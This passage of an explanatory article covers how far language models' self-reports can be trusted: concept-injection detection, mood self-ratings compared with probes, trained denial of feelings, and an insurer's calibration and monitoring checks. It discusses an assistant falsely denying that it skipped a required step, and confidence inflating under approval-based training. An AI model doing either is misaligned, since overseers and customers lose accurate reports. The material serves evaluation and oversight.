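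- **Timing.** Wrong guesses appeared about 12 words into Qwen's response. Correct ones came later, after about 15 to 43 words depending on the layer, as if steering needed time to overcome the default guess.

The detection rates probably include some bias towards "yes" on questions that resemble the experiment. At many layers, Qwen was just as likely to report an injection when asked about another model as when asked about itself. At its best layer and the highest strength, it said "yes" 29% of the time when asked whether the researcher had given it the feeling of having hands, and 16% of the time when asked whether Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. It reported injections in itself more often than this, so the bias doesn't explain the whole effect.

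A model that misses a detection may still have had the information. In trials where the final answer was "no", the middle layers often favoured "yes" 10 to 1,000 times more strongly than in control trials, and late layers then suppressed this signal.

Gemma-3-27B seems to do better at naming the injected concept. In *Did I See It or Think It?*, Khezresmaeilzadeh, Azizi and colleagues (2026) tested it and five other models that accept images as well as text. When shown a plain grey image, Gemma reported an injection in 44.7% of injected trials and named the exact concept in 31.3%. To measure the effect of steering alone, the researchers kept the injection but asked only for the first word that came to mind. The model then wrote the concept 3.3% of the time. If steering explained all the correct names, the two prompts should have given similar results.

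This is evidence that Gemma has some access to the content, but it relies on a single comparison prompt. Lederman and Mahowald found that small changes in wording can change a model's default word. Without injection, Qwen gives "apple" a probability of 97% after "Name a word" but only 2% after "Name the first word that comes to mind". Asking for the first word may therefore understate how often steering alone would produce the concept. None of the other models in the set of six showed the same advantage. Qwen3-VL-8B detected 61.3% of injections and named the concept in 3.3%, less than the 8.7% it reached through steering alone.

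Tests with images also showed that a model can easily confuse an injected concept with something in its input. When the image contained an unrelated object, Gemma's rate of correct reports fell from about 35% to 3%. At twice the usual injection strength, it listed the injected concept as visible in the image 51% of the time. With a reworded prompt and no injection, it reported an injected thought for 93% of pictures of objects and gave associations such as "temptation" for an apple. A low false-alarm rate with one prompt therefore does not guarantee a low rate with another.

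### Whether detection counts as introspection

Singh and colleagues argue that a test of introspection, in the strong sense of inspecting one's own states, must meet two conditions. It must require privileged access, so the answer cannot be inferred from the input alone. It must also require second-order computation, meaning that the report comes from a representation about another representation, such as "my normal state has changed".

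Singh and colleagues show that some popular tests fail to meet the condition of privileged access. In one design, researchers compute a number from a model's activations for each of many sentences and use it to sort the sentences into two groups. They show the model examples with group labels, then ask it to label new sentences. This task can be done without reading the model's activations. Singh and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the input embeddings, the vectors that represent the words before the first layer processes them, and it did as well as the model or better. In a related version, the labels depended on whether a sentence described something unethical. When the researchers replaced these labels with arbitrary ones that still corresponded to a direction in the activations, the model's accuracy fell almost to the level of always giving the more common label.

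Concept injection meets the condition of privileged access, because the text is the same with and without an injection. The objection is that "someone changed my activations" and "something is unusual" are true in the same trials, so the results can't show which of them the model detects. Singh and colleagues added a third kind of trial, in which they left the activations alone but emphasized a topic in the prompt with sentences such as "You are obsessed with apples". Gemma-3-27B reported an injection in none of the control trials, 11% of the injected trials and 48% of the trials with these prompts.

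Giving the model a separate option for prompt manipulation did not solve the problem. With one version of the instructions, Llama-3.1-70B answered "injection" in 40% of the injected trials and "prompt manipulation" in 38%. When the prompt was manipulative, the model most often answered that nothing had happened.

This is strong evidence that these models' reports don't identify an injection as the cause, but weaker evidence about what the models can detect inside themselves. A model that reads a long list of commands to talk about apples and then reports that nothing happened has missed something obvious, so it may just be bad at the sorting task. The choice of layer could also have made the task harder. The researchers used the layer with the most accurate detection, which for Llama was layer 2 of 80. A change so close to the input may affect later layers in much the same way as different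 text would. Lindsey's best results, by contrast, came from about two-thirds of the way through the model.

The condition of second-order computation is harder to test. Singh and colleagues imagine a rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever the activations exceed a certain size. Its reports could be very accurate, but the rule would be no more introspective than any other part of the program. They suggest three kinds of evidence that a model has something more:

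- The internal signal responds to many kinds of abnormal processing, if that is what it is supposed to represent.
- Other parts of the model use the signal, for example to hedge an answer.
- The signal follows the injection itself and not a side effect, such as unusually large activations.

No current experiment provides all three. Lindsey also requires that a report be based on an internal representation of the state, and says that the experiments offer only indirect evidence of such a representation.

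### Weaker definitions and their problems

Zou and colleagues reply that detecting an internal change is already a form of introspection. They require only that the report depends on the change, that this dependence runs through the model's internals and not its written text, and that the report isn't just the injected concept put into words. Singh and colleagues agree that introspection has weaker meanings. Some philosophers hold that people know their own minds by the same kind of inference they use to understand others, and an AI system could meet that standard more easily.

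*Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* (Comșa and Shanahan, 2025) gives a still weaker definition, under which a self-report is introspective if it accurately describes an internal state that helped cause the report. This excludes pure imitation, such as when Google's Gemini was asked how it had written a poem about elephants and claimed to have read the poem aloud several times, which it had no means of doing. But the definition includes a case in which a Gemini model correctly inferred that its temperature setting was low from the consistency and focus of its recent replies.

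Song and colleagues object that anyone who read the same replies could have reached the same conclusion. This case therefore fails their stricter definition, which compares the model with a third party that uses no more computation. In their temperature experiment, both the subject and the style of the requested sentence influenced the reports. Three of the four models reported a high temperature more often for sentences about fictional creatures than for those about elephants. When the models judged only clearly high or low settings, they did no better than chance.

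Whether concept injection meets the stricter definition depends on what the third party can see. Someone who reads only the conversation can't detect an injection before the model mentions it, so the model has an advantage. A developer who can run the model doesn't need its report, because comparing its activations with those from a normal run would catch every injection and take about as much computation as asking the question.

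An engineer can conclude much the same from a report whichever definition is used. If the prompt has a low false-alarm rate, the report "I detect an injected thought" is evidence that something unusual has happened, but it is poor evidence of the cause and, for most of the models tested, of the thought's content.

### Ratings of mood and similar states

Some evaluations ask models to rate states such as happiness on a scale. Nobody knows the right answer, so researchers have to compare the rating with another measure of the state. *Don't Ask* (Martorell and Bianchi, 2026) makes this comparison for happiness, interest, focus and impulsiveness in eight models with 1 to 27 billion parameters.

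Each model had 100 conversations of ten turns with a simulated user. After every reply, the researchers asked the model how happy it was "right now, from 0 to 9", and had it rate the other states the same way. They left the questions and ratings out of the conversation that followed, so that one rating couldn't affect the next.

For comparison, the researchers built a probe for each state. They had the model answer neutral questions under opposite instructions, for example to act happy or sad, and used the difference in activations as the probe's direction. To check the probes, they pushed the activations along each direction while the model wrote replies. A judge comparing pairs of replies picked the one pushed towards the named state 63% to 97% of the time, depending on the model and the state.

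The researchers read each probe before and after the rating question. The eight models and four states make 32 combinations.

| When the probe was read | Combinations with a significant positive link to the rating | Share of rating variance explained in those combinations |
|---|---|---|
| Before the question, averaged over the model's last reply | 13 of 32 | 2.0% |
| After the question, at the start of the answer | 19 of 32 | 13.6% |

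These shares correspond to correlations of roughly 0.14 and 0.37. The second may overstate the link between ratings and mood, because the model is about to write the rating at that point, and the probe may partly pick up whether the number will be high or low. For three of the four states, the ratings and probe readings moved in opposite directions over the ten turns. On average, the models rated themselves happier, more interested and more focused, while the probe readings for all three fell.

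Asking the question also shifted the probe readings by a median of 3.1 standard deviations, compared with the start of the model's next normal reply. A question about the length of the previous reply shifted them just as much, so the shift may only reflect that the model is about to write a single digit instead of a normal reply. It doesn't show that asking about happiness makes a model happier or sadder. Readings from consecutive normal replies had a median correlation of 0.50, which dropped to 0.12 when the second reading came after the question, so the rating comes from a state that has little in common with the one before the question.

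Pushing the activations along a probe's direction changed the rating as expected in 25 of the 32 combinations, so the ratings aren't arbitrary. But they are not very specific, since a rating was most closely linked to the probe for the right state in only 9 combinations, and matching probes to ratings at random would give 8. A more sensitive comparison found that ratings were linked slightly more closely to the right probe. The models' ratings of themselves also rose and fell with their ratings of how the user seemed, almost as closely as with their ratings of how "the assistant" seemed, so much of what the ratings measure may be the general tone of the conversation.

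### What this means for welfare assessments

A welfare assessment examines whether an AI system might have interests that matter morally and, if so, how well it is doing. Martorell and Bianchi cite two of Anthropic's published model reports, on Claude Opus 4.7 and on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, as examples of assessments in which models rate their own sentiment. One of the reports compared the ratings with emotion probes and found moderate correlations at most. The probes measured the model's state after the question, so they can't show whether the ratings describe its state beforehand.

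Martorell and Bianchi's controls would be useful in any such assessment. An assessor can read a probe before the question as well as after it, ask an unrelated question in the same format, and ask the model to rate the user. If the model's ratings of itself and the user move together, the assessor can learn little from them about the model in particular. The results should be treated with caution because the largest model tested had 27 billion parameters, and the models in welfare assessments are probably much larger. Within the range tested, however, larger models' ratings did not follow the earlier state more closely.

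Post-training adds a more basic difficulty, because developers can train a model to deny having feelings or to claim them. *Consciousness with the Serial Numbers Filed Off* (DeTure, 2026), which an independent researcher wrote with Claude, presents DenialBench, a benchmark that measures denial in 4,595 conversations with 115 models. DeTure first asks a model which creative writing prompt it would choose purely for enjoyment. The model responds to that prompt and then fills in a survey about what the activity was like.

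Models denied having preferences in 11.4% of conversations and denied having experiences in 18.0% of surveys, but the averages hide very large differences:

| Model | Denial at the first question | Denial in the survey |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0% | 50% |
| GPT-5.1 | 5% | 85% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 2.5% | 100% |
| Qwen 3.5 models | 82–95% | 82–95% |

These differences probably don't reflect what the models' internal states are like. Kimi-K2.5 went from almost no denial to complete denial within the same conversations, so the form of the question matters. DeTure attributes the differences between models mainly to training. Welfare ratings from a Qwen model and a Claude model may therefore differ because their developers wanted them to talk about themselves differently. The survey could also encourage claims of experience, since its introduction cites research on introspection in language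 models.

DeTure argues that a model trained to misdescribe its own states can't be trusted to report accurately on anything else about itself. This assumes that the denials are false. A model that chooses a writing prompt has a preference in the sense that it favours some options, but its denial may be about feeling enjoyment, which nobody can check. DenialBench also doesn't measure whether models that deny more are worse at other self-reports, such as confidence estimates.

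The concept injection results suggest that a habit of denial hides real detections, so a "no" from a trained model is weak evidence that nothing happened. The habit also seems to reduce false alarms, which makes a "yes" more informative. Researchers can measure both effects for injections because they know which trials contained one, but they have no such record of whether a model is happy. If a developer removed a trained denial, or trained a model to affirm its feelings, its happiness ratings would change, but nobody could tell from the new ratings whether they had become more accurate.

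## Using self-assessments in a deployed system

Suppose an insurer builds an assistant that answers customers' questions about their policies. The assistant states its confidence in each answer, and software either sends the answer to the customer or passes the question to staff. The insurer judges that a wrong answer does nine times as much harm as a right one does good, so by the threshold rule the software sends an answer only if the stated confidence is at least 0.9. All the figures for this insurer are invented.

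### How many labelled cases a check needs

The team starts with 100 old questions that staff have already answered correctly, and the assistant gets 90 right. The usual 95% margin of error for a share p measured on n cases is

1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

If the measured accuracy is 90% and the margin of error is about 6 percentage points, the real accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 84% to 96%. Reducing the margin to 2 points takes about 865 cases.

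The formula understates the margin of error on small tests. If every answer is right, it gives a margin of zero, however few questions there were. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated tests with 100 questions and found that the formula's 95% intervals contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time. They recommend a Bayesian interval or the Wilson interval, which statistical software can calculate. For 20 right answers out of 20, the Wilson interval runs from 84% to 100%.

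Related questions also provide less information than unrelated ones. If the 100 questions cover 20 policy documents, and the assistant gets all five questions on a document right or all five wrong, the test provides only about as much information as 20 unrelated questions.

The team therefore labels 865 new questions on a wide range of policies:

| | Right | Wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Released to the customer | 674 | 26 | 700 |
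| Passed to staff | 104 | 61 | 165 |

Of the released answers, 3.7% are wrong, with a Wilson interval from 2.5% to 5.4%. The threshold also stops 61 of the 87 wrong answers, or 70%. This figure is much less certain, with a margin of about 10 points, because its sample is only the 87 wrong answers. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) likewise counts only the known positive cases as the sample for recall, the share of those cases that a classifier finds.

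The assistant also reports whether it opened the customer's policy before answering. To test these reports, the team collects 300 cases in which the log shows that the assistant broke its instructions by not opening the policy. The assistant admits this in all 300. Its true rate of false denial may still be as high as about 1%, because at that rate it would have about a 5% chance (0.99<sup>300</sup>) of admitting all 300.

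Drug safety researchers call this the rule of three. After n cases without an event, the upper limit of the 95% interval is about 3/n. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that the rule also works for subgroups. If only 30 of the 300 cases involved home insurance, the limit for home insurance is about 10%. The limit applies only to the kind of misconduct tested, so it is not evidence of whether the assistant would admit to inventing a policy clause.

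### Errors that cancel in the average

Suppose the assistant answers 100 questions about car insurance and 100 about travel insurance, each with a confidence of 0.92. It gets 98 of the car questions and 86 of the travel questions right. Its overall accuracy is 92%, so it looks perfectly calibrated.

If a right answer scores 1 point and a wrong one scores −9, the car answers (98 right, 2 wrong) total 80 points and the travel answers (86 right, 14 wrong) total −40. Releasing every answer therefore scores 40 points, while passing the travel questions to staff scores 80. A single correction for all questions, such as temperature scaling, can't fix this, so the insurer needs either a separate correction for travel insurance or a rule that sends those questions to staff.

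Such cancellation also occurs in real data. In *Discovery of Hidden Miscalibration Regimes*, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2026) tested 12 models on four datasets. For each question, they subtracted the model's confidence from the result (1 if correct, 0 if not), then averaged the differences over similar questions. They trained the similarity measure to make these local averages as far from zero as possible, and checked the regions it found on new questions. In 18 of the 48 combinations of model and dataset, calibration error in the worst region was at least 0.06 higher than overall. That region contained 41% of the test questions on average.

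The models had not gone through post-training, so the figures may differ for finished assistants. The method is still useful when a team doesn't know which groups to compare. A team can also group answers by features of the model's written reasoning. *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models* (2026) fitted corrections to such groups without using topic labels. On all four datasets, these corrections improved calibration within topics more than one overall correction did.

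Calibration needs to be checked separately in each language, and a translated test may not be enough. *Beyond Calibration* (Kale, 2026) asked GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 for their confidence before and after answering questions in English and Marathi, an Indian language. Some of the Marathi questions were translations, and native speakers wrote another 201 about local events, using Marathi news reports. The table gives the expected calibration error (ECE).

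| Questions | GPT-5.4, before answering | GPT-5.4, after | Claude, before answering | Claude, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English trivia | 0.195 | 0.194 | 0.071 | 0.077 |
| The same trivia in Marathi | 0.205 | 0.189 | 0.122 | 0.122 |
| Local questions in Marathi | 0.421 | 0.287 | 0.378 | 0.255 |

Translation made little difference for GPT-5.4 and a moderate one for Claude, but both models were much worse calibrated on local questions. Their confidence on these questions also barely separated right answers from wrong ones, with AUROCs of 0.58 and 0.62 even when given after answering. Kale cautions that the local questions differ from the translated ones in other ways, so the whole gap can't be attributed to their being local. The insurer would do better to have local staff write some of the test questions, for example about a regional flood scheme, than to only translate the English test.

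Ten topics in three languages make 30 groups, and measuring each one with a margin of 2 points would take about 26,000 labelled cases. With 100 cases per group, the total is 3,000 and the margin is about 6 points. One or two of the 30 groups will probably fall outside their 95% intervals by chance, so the team should take a second sample from any group with a surprising result. The team should also compare user groups, such as customers writing in a second language.

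### What people do with the assistant's confidence

Customers and staff will see the assistant's answers, so the insurer also has to know how they react. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, studied this with 301 people and three models. Participants read a question and the model's explanation of its answer, then estimated the probability that the answer was right. Scores based on the models' token probabilities distinguished right answers from wrong ones with AUROCs of about 0.75 to 0.78. The estimates of people who read the models' normal explanations reached only 0.59 to 0.60, so the explanations didn't convey useful information that the models had about their errors.

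Longer explanations made people more confident without helping them tell right answers from wrong ones. Wording also had a large effect. People trusted "I am sure" most, "I am somewhat sure" less, and "I am not sure" least. Steyvers and colleagues then kept only the responses whose wording matched the model's confidence. For these responses, people's estimates were better calibrated and better at separating right answers from wrong ones. This is a simulation using existing responses, but it supports letting software choose the wording from a tested confidence score.

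Whether to show staff an explanation or a number seems to depend on the task. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) gave students ten hard problems with answers from an AI that was right on six. On visual puzzles, students who saw probabilities corrected 37.5% of the AI's errors, while those who saw a written explanation corrected 16.2%. But neither the differences between the kinds of support (p = 0.055) nor the differences in accuracy were statistically significant.

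On logic questions from a law school entrance test, explanations from the model did best:

| Shown with the AI's answer | Student accuracy | Followed right answers | Corrected wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 48.5% | 62.5% | 27.5% |
| Probabilities | 47.0% | 55.0% | 35.0% |
| Explanation by an expert | 55.5% | 68.3% | 36.2% |
| Explanation by the model | 72.5% | 89.2% | 47.5% |

Here the differences in accuracy and in corrected errors were significant. However, the paper gives identical test statistics for both, so one may be a copying mistake. Each group had only 20 students. The probabilities may have helped little because the model often assigned very high probabilities to wrong answers. Insurance questions are closer to the logic questions than to the visual puzzles, but even with the best support, students missed more than half of the AI's errors.

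A third option is to show how often the AI was right on similar past cases. In *Beyond Predictions* (2025), Behzad, Gurney and colleagues asked 272 people to judge whether someone earned more than $80,000, with different kinds of help from an AI that was right 80% of the time.

| Help from the AI | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 78.0% |
| Its answer | 79.0% |
| Its answer and overall accuracy | 79.6% |
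| Its answer and confidence | 82.5% |
| Its answer, overall accuracy and accuracy on similar cases | 81.5% |

Only the groups shown the AI's confidence or its accuracy on similar cases did significantly better than people without help. Both groups were less likely to follow the AI's errors when the number shown was low, but more likely to follow them when it was misleadingly high. In the misleadingly high cases, the confidence group's odds of following an error were 2.8 times those of people who saw only the answer, and the accuracy group's odds were 1.9 times as high. The difference between the confidence and accuracy groups was not significant.

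*Beyond Confidence Scores* (2026) presents these results to physicians and describes information about accuracy on similar cases as especially valuable when the AI was wrong but confident. The original results don't support this, since people shown that information followed the AI's overconfident errors more often than people who saw only the answer.

Other experiments suggest that showing a confidence score alone isn't enough. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), the AI's confidence did not strongly predict whether people switched to its answer, but explanations that cited evidence from the question increased appropriate switching by 12%. The insurer could therefore show staff the policy clause behind each answer, along with the assistant's accuracy on similar questions. Before release, the insurer should test the display on its staff, including some confident wrong answers, and measure separately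 how often they accept right answers and how often they correct wrong ones.

### What to recheck when something changes

In routine use, staff review only the questions that the software passes to them. Confident wrong answers go straight to customers, and the insurer may never hear about them. The team therefore also needs to review a random sample of released answers. Reviewing 20 a week gives a sample of 100 in five weeks, which would usually be enough to reveal a fall in accuracy from 96% to 90%.

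*When Your Model Stops Working* (2026) points out that daily statistical tests at the usual 5% level will almost certainly raise false alarms within a year, even if nothing changes. If the tests are independent, 365 of them would produce about 18 false alarms on average. The paper offers a method that controls false alarms over continuous monitoring. A simpler alternative is to fix a few test dates in advance. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report by the US standards agency NIST, describes how often to check as an open question.

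Some changes call for an immediate check:

| Change | What may no longer hold | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| New model version or settings | Accuracy, calibration and honesty about actions | Rerun all the tests and refit the threshold |
| New prompt | The meaning of a given confidence score | Rerun the confidence tests, including long conversations |
| Different customers or questions | Calibration, even if the model is the same | Label a new random sample |
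| New insurance products or rules | The answers that the team had marked as correct | Update the labels before testing |

The insurer may not know that the model has changed, because providers sometimes update models under the same name. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) notes that asking the model does not solve this, because the changed parameters also produce its description of itself. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) recommends staying on one exact version where possible and rerunning a set of known cases after every change.

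*RADE* (2026) suggests counting the requests whose outcome differs between two versions of the software. Suppose a team tests an update on 865 questions. The new version releases 20 answers that the old one passed to staff, and passes to staff 23 that the old one released. The total passed to staff rises only from 165 to 168, but 43 questions have a different outcome. Staff should check the 20 newly released answers first. Running the old version twice shows how many outcomes change by chance. The count misses changes in an answer's content when the outcome stays the same, so the team also has to mark the answers again.

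Accuracy alone is not a sufficient test of a model update. *Continual Calibration* (2026) found that fine-tuning can make confidence thresholds unreliable before accuracy falls, and recommends refitting the thresholds on a small set of held-out cases for each task. Testing with single questions can also miss problems that appear in longer conversations. In *Self-Anchoring Calibration Drift in Large Language Models* (2026), calibration error rose significantly over five turns for two of three models.

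When only the mix of easy and hard questions has changed, a small sample may be enough for a rough correction. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* cites work in which 50 labelled examples restored most of the lost calibration. The correction multiplies each answer's odds of being right by the ratio of the new overall odds to the old. If accuracy falls from 90% (odds of 9) to 80% (odds of 4), a confidence of 0.9 becomes 0.8, and the software should pass that answer to staff. The correction assumes that right and wrong answers each get the same spread of confidence scores as before. With 50 cases, the new accuracy has a margin of error of about 11 percentage points, so the insurer should collect more cases before relying on the result.

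### When confidence affects rewards

A model's confidence reports can become less truthful once they affect the rewards used to train it. Suppose the insurer's developer trains the assistant on customer ratings. Customers approve 90% of confidently worded answers in which they discover no error, and 70% of cautious ones. The assistant has an answer with a 60% chance of being right.

- If customers discover only one error in ten before rating, confident wording wins approval 0.9 × (1 − 0.4 × 0.1) = 86% of the time. Training favours it over cautious wording.
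- If customers discover every error, confident wording wins approval 0.9 × 0.6 = 54% of the time. Training favours caution.

Many insurance errors are discovered only when a customer makes a claim, so the first case is more realistic. Steyvers and colleagues found that people trusted confident wording and long explanations more, which makes the risk plausible, but they didn't train a model on people's approval.

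The same thing can happen without any training. If managers choose between two prompts by how few questions reach staff, they will tend to choose the one that makes the assistant state higher confidence, whether or not its answers are more accurate. Staff approvals can also be misleading if reviewers see the confidence first and accept high-confidence answers without checking them.

The insurer can reduce these effects by using a proper scoring rule to reward the assistant's stated confidence, and by checking its answers only against correct answers established by people who haven't seen that confidence. As in OpenAI's confession training, the insurer also shouldn't use the assistant's admissions of misconduct to penalize it during training. If the assistant admits that it didn't open a policy, engineers can still change the software so that it always opens the policy.

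### A sequence of checks

The limits below suit this insurer, and another system would need its own. The first five checks come before release.

| Check | Result that should stop or limit use |
|---|---|
| 1. Compare confidence with a simple predictor based on topic and question length | Confidence predicts errors no better: use the simple predictor to choose cases for staff |
| 2. Test the threshold on new labelled questions | The interval for wrong released answers extends above 10%: staff review every answer |
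| 3. Repeat the test by topic, language and user group | A group's interval extends above 10%, or it has too few cases to tell: staff handle that group |
| 4. Compare reports about actions with logs in at least 300 known cases of misconduct | Any false denial: rely on logs, and use the reports only to find cases to investigate |
| 5. Try the display on staff, with confident errors included | Staff correct fewer errors than they do without the confidence score: remove it from the display |
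| 6. Release to a small share of customers and review a random sample | More than 10% of released answers are wrong: return to full staff review |
| 7. Rerun the tests after every change | The new version fails check 2, 3 or 4: restore the old version, or send the affected questions to staff |
| 8. Compare confidence with accuracy over time, using reviewers who can't see the confidence | Confidence rises but accuracy doesn't: raise the threshold and stop training on the feedback responsible |
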